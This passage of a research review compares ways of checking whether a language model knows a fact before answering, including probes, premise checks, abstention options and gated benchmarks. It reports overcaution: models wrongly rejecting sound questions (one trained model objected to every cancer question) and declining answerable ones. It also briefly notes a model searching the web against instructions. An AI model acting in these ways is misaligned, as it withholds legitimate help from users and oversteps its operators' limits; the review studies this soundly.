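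knowledge = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in three of the pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true gave the correct ranking for five pairs. A probe ranked all eight correctly, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

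The probe's measure of knowledge was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A few of these cases may be luck, since even a random score sometimes puts the right answer first.

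This probe evaluates existing answers, so it can't replace a check made before the model answers. If a model has stored a fact but almost never states it, an operator gains nothing by letting the question through, so a "no" from the check is still useful. A probe for deciding which questions to ask should therefore be trained on whether the model answers correctly rather than whether it can recognise the answer.

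Generating more answers recovers only some of this knowledge. The models in Gekhman and colleagues' study normally had an accuracy of 21.2%. Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among those answers, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

### What probes can't show, and who can use them

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering, which changes the activations, provides better evidence that the model uses the information, although a large enough change can also produce behaviour that would never occur naturally. In the experiments by Itai and colleagues, the largest changes made Qwen repeat itself or produce other broken text.

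A probe's score also doesn't show what kind of information the probe detects, which may be how famous a name is, or a question's topic or wording. Wagner's probes scored 0.97–0.99 on new questions from SelfAware, but only 0.65–0.70 on CREPE without further training. An operator should therefore test a probe on the kinds of questions users will ask, and compare it with a classifier given only the question's words.

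Comparing probes with verbal checks is also somewhat unfair, because probes learn from labelled examples and verbal checks usually don't. Park and colleagues showed that training can greatly improve a model's yes/no judgements about what it knows. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the probes' training rather than from information the model can't express. The tests of Internal Confidence avoid this problem, and they showed modest gains.

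Most of these experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated theirs on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and their classifier again made better decisions than the models. The best commercial models may be better at judging their own knowledge, in which case a probe would help less.

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. The model's developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. People who use a commercial model through an app or a paid service normally receive only its text, sometimes with word probabilities, so they have to rely on a verbal check or on the probability of a yes.

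## Experiments that withhold or redirect questions after the check

A check can sort questions well and still leave users with worse replies, because it blocks too many good questions or because the model handles the flagged ones badly. To test for this, researchers have to let the model's answer to the check change what happens next, then grade the final replies. Most such experiments used premise checks or general tests of whether a question is answerable, so their results apply only partly to a plain "Do you know X?" check.

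### Early versions

One of the simplest designs puts the check in the same prompt as the question. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions, a quarter of which rest on a false premise. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, although he was kept from playing because of his vaccination status. In April 2023, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 pointed out 32–67% of the false premises without being told to check for them, while the older T5 and PaLM models caught fewer than 2%. Several models could correct a false premise once the prompt included "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering". But Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Let It Hallucinate* that telling models to look for false premises also made them worse at answering questions with valid premises.

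That design doesn't withhold any questions, because the model still decides what to write. Luo and colleagues' method, Self-Familiarity, does include a way to block questions. It tests whether the model can guess a name from its own explanation, rather than asking "Do you know X?", because the researchers expected vague replies to that question and thought it required strong reasoning. The model first explains the name, and the software blanks out any words of the name that appear in the explanation. The model then tries to recover the name from what is left. The familiarity score is the probability the model gives to the best reply containing the name.

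The software blocks a request if the average score of its names, weighted towards the rarer ones, is too low. Suppose a request mentions a rare drug that scores 0.1 and a common disease that scores 0.9, and the drug counts twice as much as the disease. The average is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. A familiar name can therefore partly offset the low score of an unfamiliar one.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 515 requests about 180 concepts, 74 of them invented. The score had an AUROC of 0.92–0.93 on all four models and sorted 85–88% of requests correctly. The best of seven rival methods reached 0.87 on Vicuna-13B but only 0.70–0.74 on the other three models. These figures measure how well the score sorts requests, not how many false or correct answers the block prevented.

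### Rejecting true premises

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured both sides of that trade-off for premise checks. They used four benchmarks that contain both sound questions and ones with false premises. (QA)² uses real search queries, and CREPE uses questions from the Reddit forum described earlier. Syn-QA² contains pairs of questions built from a database, including one about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Cancer-Myth contains patient-style questions that a language model wrote and physicians verified.

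They ran Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models with several methods:

- The model simply answers the question.
- An instruction tells the model to look for errors in the question first.
- A premise check asks whether the question contains a false assumption. After a yes, a new prompt tells the model that it does and asks for an explanation. After a no, the model answers normally.
- The model lists the question's premises, judges each one, and uses the verdicts to write its reply. One variant, PreWoMe, has the model write itself advice on how to answer.
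- Software rewrites the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best, either on false-premise questions alone or on both kinds.

They also tried two methods that alter the small models themselves, by switching off some components or by further training.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, 1 means the reply accepted or ignored the premise, and 5 means it fully corrected the premise. On a sound question, 1 means the reply wrongly called the premise false, and 5 means it answered without objecting. Gemini's grades on the other three benchmarks were close enough to those of three human graders that it could replace any one of the three.

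In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence, calculated from the published grades.

| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Weighted score | Share of false premises needed to beat answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
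| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| Look for errors first | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 53% |
| Judge each premise | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 50% |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% |
| Premise check | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |

The weighted score reflects how often people really ask false-premise questions, which Wang and colleagues put at about 13%:

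weighted score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

This gives 0.13 × 4.70 + 0.87 × 1.21 = 1.66 for the premise check and 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.63 for answering directly. The check gains 2.51 points on each false-premise question but loses 3.79 on each sound one, and sound questions are nearly seven times as common. The check would score higher than answering directly only if more than 60% of questions had false premises.

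Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is the best method under this score. On Cancer-Myth, however, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does equally well, with both methods averaging about 4.65 across the four amounts of outside evidence tested. On CREPE, the tuned prompt scores 4.56 without outside evidence, compared with 4.85 for answering directly. Including sound questions in the tuning can evidently reduce the trade-off, but not in every case.

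The scale favours direct answers. A reply to a sound question gets full marks for not objecting, even if the answer is wrong, so a model that never challenges anyone scores 5 on most questions without knowing anything. The scale also penalises accepting a false premise no more than challenging a true one, though a patient who acts on a false belief about cancer may come to far more harm than one who receives a needless correction. By the earlier break-even calculation, the premise check would be worthwhile at a 13% rate if accepting a false premise were about ten times as harmful as a wrong challenge, or about four times as harmful for PreWoMe.

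The 13% is a rough estimate from 100 questions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One researcher labelled messages that ended in a question mark until 100 had a clear label, and two others then each labelled half of these. They agreed with the first labels 85% of the time, so about as many questions were disputed as had false premises. Sampling error alone allows a true rate of roughly 8–21%. The researchers also skipped questions they couldn't judge without expertise, and warn that false premises may be more common in medicine or law. Earlier studies of natural questions found rates of 21% and 25%. Even at 25%, the tuned prompt is the only method in the table that would beat answering directly.

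### Why the checks reject so much

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave the models correctly written premises and asked whether each was true or false. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 93 of 100 false cancer premises but also called 78 of 116 true ones false. If 13% of all premises were false, only about 17% of those it rejected would actually be false.

Wang and colleagues think the models reject whatever they can't confirm. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it accepted only "true" or "false", with no option for uncertainty. Some of the premises are also doubtful out of context. In one question, an oncologist has advised a patient to end a pregnancy, and the recorded premise is that doing so "is recommended for breast cancer treatment". A model given this premise without the patient's story could reasonably reject it. Gemini did much better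 on Syn-QA², where the premises are simple facts, and recognised 222 of 300 true ones.

The small models were worse, with Qwen2.5 7B accepting 18 of the 116 true cancer premises and Olmo 3 7B accepting 20. Wagner had found the same tendency in Llama, which challenged 57% of sound premises when told to look for false ones. Further training can worsen this tendency. After training on Cancer-Myth, Qwen wrongly challenged every sound cancer question in the test. All the cancer questions in its training had false premises, and all the sound questions came from another dataset, so the model had probably learned to object to any question about cancer.

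### Permission to abstain

A model allowed to say "unsure" can also withhold answers it could have given. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with open models. Each model was first allowed to reply "unsure", then tested again with that reply filtered out, so that its next most likely answer was used. On questions about well-known things in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, this raised Llama 3 70B's share of right answers from 11.2% to 23.0%. Other models gained less. Llama 2 70B gained 2.3 percentage points on the same questions and nothing on questions about popular films.

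These gains exclude the wrong answers that came out with the right ones. More than half of Llama 3 8B's original replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, yet the filter added right answers on only 3.8% of the questions about well-known things. The filter therefore recovered a right answer from fewer than 8% of those replies. For that model, the option to answer "unsure" seems to have prevented far more wrong answers than right ones.

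Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared two ways to stop models from running pointless searches on questions nobody can answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. They either gave the model permission to abstain or had it judge whether the question was answerable before trying to answer it, which is the self-check version. Their benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or the question is too vague. The table gives averages for six models that could search Wikipedia.

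| Method | Right answers to answerable questions | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Self-check first | 69.9% | 61.5% |

On average, the self-check did little better than the plain instruction, which fits the small gain Park and colleagues found from splitting a question in two. But results varied widely between models. With the self-check, GPT-4o-mini lost 6 points of accuracy on answerable questions, and Llama 3.3 70B lost none.

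In 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, the self-check would add about 57 correct abstentions and lose 7 or 8 right answers. If only 13% were unanswerable, it would add about 15 correct abstentions and lose 13 right answers. The self-check would then be worth using only if a bad answer does nearly as much harm as a right one does good.

### An instruction or a hard block

An instruction to withhold an answer relies on the model to comply, while a hard block uses software to stop the reply whatever the model does. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) compared the two methods on three older OpenAI models, using 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group came with a text that contained the answer. In the other four groups, the text was missing, lacked the answer or contradicted itself, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that the model had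 no basis for.

Hintsanen's block works on draft answers, so it isn't a prior check. It combines three measurements: how much three drafts agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and what share of the reply's content words appear in the supplied text (C).

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

The software blocks the reply if the result is above 0.55. The table shows how many of the 50 questions each model answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained.

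| Model | Neither | Instruction | Block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 | 3 | 12 | 2 |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each decline only one of the ten answerable questions, while the block declined none. The block had a clearer weakness when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, and the block let 7 of 10 such answers through.

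In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and told them to abstain when they had none. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always abstained, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 times. The block stopped 98–100% of replies from every model. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so the test shows only that the block is strict. It is strict because C is 0 in its formula when there is no text, so a reply passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. The block would probably also stop many correct answers from memory.

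The comparison does favour one feature of a two-stage check, the ability of software to withhold the target question after the model answers no. A weak model then can't go on to answer it anyway, although its yes or no may still be wrong.

### What to do after a no

If the check wrongly flags a question, the model can still answer when it is given a warning, but not when the question is withheld. Qin and colleagues tested a warning system in which software reduces the question to a simple claim and finds the closest matching facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the claim conflicts with those facts. If it does, the software adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." The table shows final accuracy averaged across six models.

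| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 88.9% |
| The question and a note that it may contain a false premise | 89.4% |
| The question and the retrieved facts | 86.1% |
| The question and a specific warning when the check found a conflict | 92.1% |

A general warning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4% but lowered Qwen2.5's from 92.4% to 86.7%. The retrieved facts alone lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 87.6% to 71.4%. All six models were more accurate with the specific warning than with the plain question, by 1 to 9 points.

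The warning depends on an accurate check. When Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a question contained a false premise, it caught 44% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 27% of the true ones. With the best retrieval method, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged 1%. On two other datasets, the model caught 73% and 19% of false claims when asked the same way, without the retrieval method. GPT-4o-mini tended to let false premises through, whereas Gemini tended to reject true ones in Wang and colleagues' study, so an operator can't assume which kind of error a premise check will make.

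The questions in this test were also easy. One was whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film, to which a model can just reply "No". A question that takes the false fact for granted is harder to reject. Since the questions came from a knowledge graph, the facts needed to check them were probably easier to find than they would be on the open web.

Search helps most when the question has an answer. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised the share of right answers on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstentions on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models correctly abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated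 this, because people write about what they know far more often than about what nobody knows.

A made-up festival is a similar case. No page states that the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival doesn't exist, and a search may return real festivals with similar names. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question stating that it was unanswerable, but this raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked these documents too low.

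Search can also change how the check itself performs. Without outside evidence, Wang and colleagues' premise check led Gemini 3 Flash to reject 94% of the sound cancer questions outright and to miss only 6% of the false premises. With web search, the model rejected 1% of the sound questions but missed 70% of the false premises, which is almost exactly how it behaved with no check.

No study appears to compare declining to answer, warning the user and searching on the same questions after the same check. The available results suggest that search suits things that are real but obscure or recent. For things that may not exist, search needs a rule for what to do when nothing relevant turns up, such as warning the user or declining to answer.

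### An easy question instead of "Do you know?"

A correct answer to a factual question is harder to fake than a claim to know the topic. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by an engineer who is not an AI researcher, describes a procedure based on this idea. With web search off, the user asks an easy factual question on the topic and checks the reply. If the model can't answer, the user doesn't rely on it for that topic. If it can, the user turns search on and asks the harder question in five separate conversations to see how much the answers vary.

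The engineer tried this on eight sports leagues, from the National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league. Each of four models was run twice. The easy question asked for the winner's score in the final game of a given season. The harder one asked for a league's total playing time, in hours, in the season that ended in 2023. There were 320 questions of each kind.

The models differed greatly in how often they guessed. When asked about games played after their training data ended, Gemini 3 Flash gave a score 69% of the time, Grok 4.2 Fast 31%, Claude Opus 4.6 13% and ChatGPT-5-mini never. Almost all of these answers were wrong. Grok also searched the web for three of the questions, although it was told not to. For seasons within its training data, Gemini always gave an answer, even for leagues it consistently got wrong.

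The engineer then compared how stable the five answers to the harder question were with how accurate they were:

stability = 1 − standard deviation ÷ mean

accuracy = 1 − |answer − truth| ÷ truth

Across the 64 combinations of model, league and run, stability accounted for 94% of the variation in average accuracy. Leaving out the 12 cases in which the model had declined the easy question raised this to 99.5%. The models' stated confidence accounted for only 2%. Some of the outliers came from consistent guessing. For example, ChatGPT-5-mini guessed how many games the teams in the Finnish league had played, and its guesses were similar enough to look reliable.

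This analysis filtered out only refusals, so wrong answers to the easy question counted as a pass. That filter is laxer than the procedure suggests, and it could not exclude a model like Gemini, which never refused. In the three runs where models gave scores for the Finnish league, every score was wrong, so a user who checked them would have stopped there. But a strict check would also have blocked ChatGPT-5-mini on the National Football League, the best-known of the eight leagues. The model had trouble giving the right year's score, though it clearly knew something about the league.

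The post doesn't report how many bad answers the filter prevented or how many good ones it blocked. The filter had few large errors to prevent, since 93% of the answers to the harder question were within 10% of the truth. The second half of the data served as a test, but it used the same leagues and questions as the first. The engineer calls the work "hypothesis-generating, not hypothesis-confirming".

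### One conversation or two

No published experiment seems to have directly compared a knowledge check in the same conversation with one in a separate conversation. The nearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who put up to eight other questions before the one they graded. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question when the earlier questions were answerable, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly when they were unanswerable.

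This fits the concern from the surveys of people that a yes could make a model more likely to answer the next question. But the earlier questions in this experiment were full questions on other subjects, not checks on the same subject, so a single yes could have a smaller effect or none.

Opening a new conversation may not be enough to keep the two answers independent. In the LessWrong experiment, the engineer at first left the model's memory of past conversations on, and the answers in different conversations became artificially alike.

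### Errors that no knowledge check can catch

Even a perfect knowledge check would let through questions that the model then gets wrong despite knowing the answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model every question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time. They then repeated the questions whose answers the model knew, with different instructions in the prompt.

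With ordinary, realistic instructions, the models got 4–5% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7–11% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Across all the types of prompt they tried, including some meant to encourage careless answers, the range was about 4–14%. Even a request to be accurate could cause an error. Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful, it named the Arctic fox. (The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.)

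Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by steering the models' activations towards those typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly. Steering adds no facts, so the difference suggests that the models did have the knowledge for many of the known questions they got wrong.

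These errors were a small share of the total for models of this size. If Llama still got every unknown question wrong, the published rates imply that they would make up about 10% of its errors on TriviaQA and 5% on Natural Questions. The share should grow as models learn more facts and make fewer errors from ignorance. In the Claude experiment described at the start, which offered a tempting wrong answer, such errors were already the majority.

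A filter based on the model's confidence can catch some of these errors, but Simhi and colleagues found that models also make them with high certainty. Neither a knowledge check nor a confidence filter would stop those. A second model might catch them, because the three models made mostly different errors of this kind, even on questions that both models in a pair could answer.

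## Benchmarks that score later answers only after an earlier one

Some benchmarks use a check to decide which of a model's answers count towards its score. Each model is then scored on its own set of questions, so the rates of two models may not be comparable.

### Scoring only what a model says it knows

In *ERBench*, Kim and colleagues (2024) came close to the two-stage design. They built questions from databases of films, footballers, airports, songs and books. They asked a model, for example, whether it knew a film and whether certain details about it were right, and counted the film as known only if the model said yes to everything.

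A target question might ask whether there was a 2009 film directed by James Cameron and starring CCH Pounder. The right answer was always yes, and the model could also say it was unsure. Oh and colleagues asked about all 1,485 films regardless of the result of the check, so they could report error rates for three different sets of films.

| Model | Films it said it knew | Errors on those | Errors on the 191 films all six models said they knew | Errors on all films |
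|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,352 | 15% | 3% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 1,266 | 35% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini Pro | 1,020 | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 426 | 52% | 39% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 656 | 70% | 44% | 85% |
| Llama 2 70B | 390 | 95% | 90% | 98% |

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro look about equally unreliable on all films, but on the films for which every model answered yes when asked if it knew them, Gemini Pro made almost four times as many errors as GPT-4. Using this shared set makes the comparison fairer because every model gets the same questions, but the set covers only 13% of the films, and probably the better-known ones. The set also depends on which models are included. Llama 2 answered yes for only 390 films, and adding another model that answers no as often could shrink the set further and change every model's score.

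In the published figures, GPT-4 was wrong about roughly 80% of the films it said it didn't know, compared with 35% of those it said it knew, so asking it first whether it knew a film was informative. For Gemini Pro, the figures were about 50% and 40%.

An error in this table means that a model denied that a real film exists, which is different from inventing one. The ranking depends heavily on each model's tendency to say yes or no. When Oh and colleagues asked whether it was true that no such film existed, Llama 2 made no errors on the films it said it knew, while GPT-3.5 was wrong 94% of the time.

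The check itself is also vulnerable to yes bias, because every correct answer to it is yes. Mistral 7B answered yes for 1,496 of the 1,500 airports. With a slightly different check, it answered yes for 1,390, but it found the one false statement among four about each of these airports only 13% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A change in how often a model passes the check can also look like a change in its reliability. After Oh and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on questions from four of the databases, its error rate on the films it said it knew fell from 15% to 5%. But it also said it knew fewer films, down from 1,352 to 438, so the error rates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from an easier set of films.

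### Filtering answers after the model gives them

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, get the preliminary result from the answer itself. Their software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a large database of linked facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the subject well enough. The software then examines the reply in three steps:

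1. A small language model decides whether the reply abstains. An abstention earns one of three possible points.
2. The software compares any other reply with the subject's Wikipedia description. It gives similarity in meaning a weight of 70% and overlap in wording a weight of 30%. If the result is below a cut-off, the reply counts as being about the wrong thing and earns nothing.
3. If the reply passes, other models check whether it states each of the three facts correctly. Each correct fact earns a point.

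Robertson and colleagues report separate error rates for the last two steps:

breadth error rate = replies about the wrong thing ÷ (all replies − abstentions)

depth error rate = wrong or missing facts ÷ facts checked

The model receives every question under this design. By the time the filter flags a reply as describing the wrong person, the model has already written about that person's children. The software never checks those false details, so they don't count towards the depth rate.

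The next table shows results for six of the 25 models. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of all requested facts that the model got right.

| Model | Abstained | Breadth error rate | Depth error rate | Facts right, out of all requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% | 33% |
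| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 56% | 50% | 52% | 11% |

GPT-5 mini had slightly lower error rates than GPT-4.1 in both breadth and depth, but it gave about half as many correct facts because it declined half the questions. Giving points for abstentions can also affect the ranking. GPT-OSS 20B has a higher overall accuracy score than Gemma 2 9B, 29% to 20%, even though it got fewer facts right.

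Splitting the error rate shows that the smallest and the commercial models differ more in breadth than in depth, which a single figure would hide. The average breadth error rate is 55% for the five smallest models and 13% for the ten commercial ones, while the average depth error rate is 52% and 29%, respectively. The commercial models usually describe the right subject but still get many details wrong, and a background check would do little to prevent those errors.

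The breadth and depth rates don't fully separate the two kinds of error, though. At the cut-off Robertson and colleagues favoured, the filter passed 95% of the replies that human judges considered about the right subject, but the judges thought only 66% of the replies it passed were. The researchers preferred a lenient filter because an off-topic reply should fail the fact check anyway, but this moves some errors from the breadth rate to the depth rate. The depth rate also counts missing facts as errors, so a reply that leaves out Williams's children raises it even if the reply invents nothing.

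### Three versions of the same question

One way to correct for yes bias is to include questions whose right answer is no. Shang, Ke and colleagues, in *OntoFact* (2024), did this with 32 models and facts from five knowledge graphs. They turned each fact into three yes/no questions:

- A nonsense version: "Was LeBron James born in N/A?"
- A plausible false version: "Was LeBron James born in Honolulu?"
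- The true version: "Was LeBron James born in Akron?"

The software asks the model about two false versions of a fact and then the true one, moving on only after a correct answer. The fact counts as known only if the model answers no, no and yes. The model OPT-13B said that Allegheny Forest was in "N/A", in California and in Pennsylvania. It would have received credit for knowing the right state if only the true version had been asked, but it receives none under this rule.

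If a model knows nothing and says yes with probability q to every question, then

chance of passing = (1 − q)² × q

A model that always answers yes never passes, and one that answers yes 90% of the time passes 0.9% of the time. The highest possible chance of passing is about 15%, for a model that answers yes a third of the time. With only the true version, these three models would pass 100%, 90% and 33% of the time.

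Requiring three correct answers wrongly blocks more facts that the model knows. If a model that knows a fact answers each version correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes all three only 73% of the time. A model that knows where James was born but often agrees with plausible suggestions fails in the same way as a model that doesn't know. The d′ measure described earlier avoids this because it doesn't require three correct answers about every fact, but it can't show which individual facts the model knows.

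A statement altered to make it false may still be true. A person is born in only one city but can win several awards, so replacing one award with another might produce a second true statement. A model that correctly says yes to it would be marked wrong.

Refusals also cause false blocks. On one set of facts, ChatGPT had an error rate of 65%, compared with 54% for the much smaller BLOOM 7B. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to its refusals to answer questions about historical figures. ChatGPT also declined some questions in the present tense that it answered in the past tense, so the researchers put most questions in the past tense.

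These percentages are shares of fact types, such as people's birthplaces, not of individual facts. Shang and colleagues counted a type as an error if the model failed on more than half of its facts. They also say that models generally did worse than a random baseline of about 54%, but that baseline comes from labelling the types at random. A model that answered each question by tossing a coin would pass only 12.5% of the facts, so it would fail on almost every type.

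### Requiring proof of knowledge

A benchmark can also require a model to demonstrate its knowledge, which is a stricter check than asking for a yes. A model that always says yes passes every "Do you know this film?" check, but it can't name the director unless it knows or guesses the name. Multiple-choice questions fall in between, since a model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time.

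In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. If the definition was correct, they scored the model on three tasks: judging whether an example fits the concept, producing an example, and editing one so that it does or doesn't fit.

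The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The "potemkin rate", which measures failures after a correct definition, was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The 0.55 means the models judged examples wrongly about 27% of the time, because guessing would give 50% errors on that task and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 represents chance. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote text that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the text didn't rhyme.

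The check had little effect on these rates, because it excluded only about 13 of the 224 definitions. Even if the models had failed every task on the excluded concepts, including them would have raised a 40% failure rate by less than four points. The study found that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it is better evidence in people, who misunderstand concepts in fewer and more predictable ways. They give examples of errors that people would be unlikely to make, but no test results from people. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

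In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter check that required several correct judgements of examples as well as a definition, but models that passed were only modestly better at judging further examples. A check of background knowledge is most useful when it resembles what the target question requires.

Tests of two-step reasoning apply the same idea to facts. To say in which decade the director of the first Harry Potter film was born, a model needs to know who directed it and when that person was born. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the "compositionality gap". Among the two-step questions for which a model answers both single-step questions correctly, it is the share that the model still gets wrong. The experiment with Claude described at the start similarly tested two facts before asking a model to choose between candidates.

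Scoring only the questions for which a model knows the background facts can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose each question requires two facts, and the model knows each fact 80% of the time, independently, and never guesses. It then knows both facts for 64% of the questions. If it answers 50% of all the questions correctly, it has answered 78% of the questions for which it knew both facts. The error rate over all questions is 50%, but the compositionality gap, which is the error rate on questions for which the model knew both facts, is 22%.

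Oh and colleagues also asked two-step questions about films, but they checked for background knowledge by asking whether the model knew the film and its details. GPT-4 answered 59% of the questions in the standard version correctly, although 98% of the relevant facts in its explanations were right. Missing facts therefore can't explain most of its errors. The prompt asked for a yes or no before the explanation, which may have led the model to commit to an answer too early. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 80%.

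Another option is to supply all the necessary facts in the prompt. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for its reasoning questions, so errors on them can't come from gaps in the model's memory. This makes it unnecessary to check the model's knowledge first and gives every model the same questions, but it doesn't test whether a model can combine facts it has to recall.

### A one-stage rate and its denominator

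*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. It uses no preliminary question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

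hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The formula leaves out fully correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give the right one. By this measure, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at its high effort setting. It got 39% of all the questions right, so the 81% applies only to the other 61%. It therefore got about 49% of all the questions wrong and answered the rest only partly or not at all.

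The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions. Model A gets 700 right and 180 wrong, and declines 120. Model B gets 300 right and 210 wrong, and declines 490.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 18% | 21% |
| Questions the model answered | 20% | 41% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 60% | 30% |

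Model A looks better on the first two measures and worse on the third, which is the one Jackson and colleagues use. Someone who relies on a model's answers will care most about the second measure. The third is more useful for measuring how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

The ranking of real models can also reverse depending on the measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% and 64%. Haiku was much less likely to guess, but about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 50% of Grok 4's, leaving aside partly correct answers.

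The formula also treats sensible and unnecessary abstentions the same. If Model A declined 200 of the questions it would have got right, its hallucination rate would fall from 60% to 36%, even though it would still give 180 wrong answers. The very small MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A model that small probably gives so few wrong answers by declining most of the questions.

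Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it. Model A scores 52 and Model B scores 9. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The researchers chose questions that were difficult for leading models, so none of these figures predicts how often a model will be wrong about everyday matters.

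### What a gated benchmark should report

A benchmark that uses a check should publish each model's coverage next to its error rate. It should also give the exact wording of the check, because the wording can affect coverage. Llama 2 claimed to know 1,011 airports under one check used by Oh and colleagues, but only one airport under another that covered different details.

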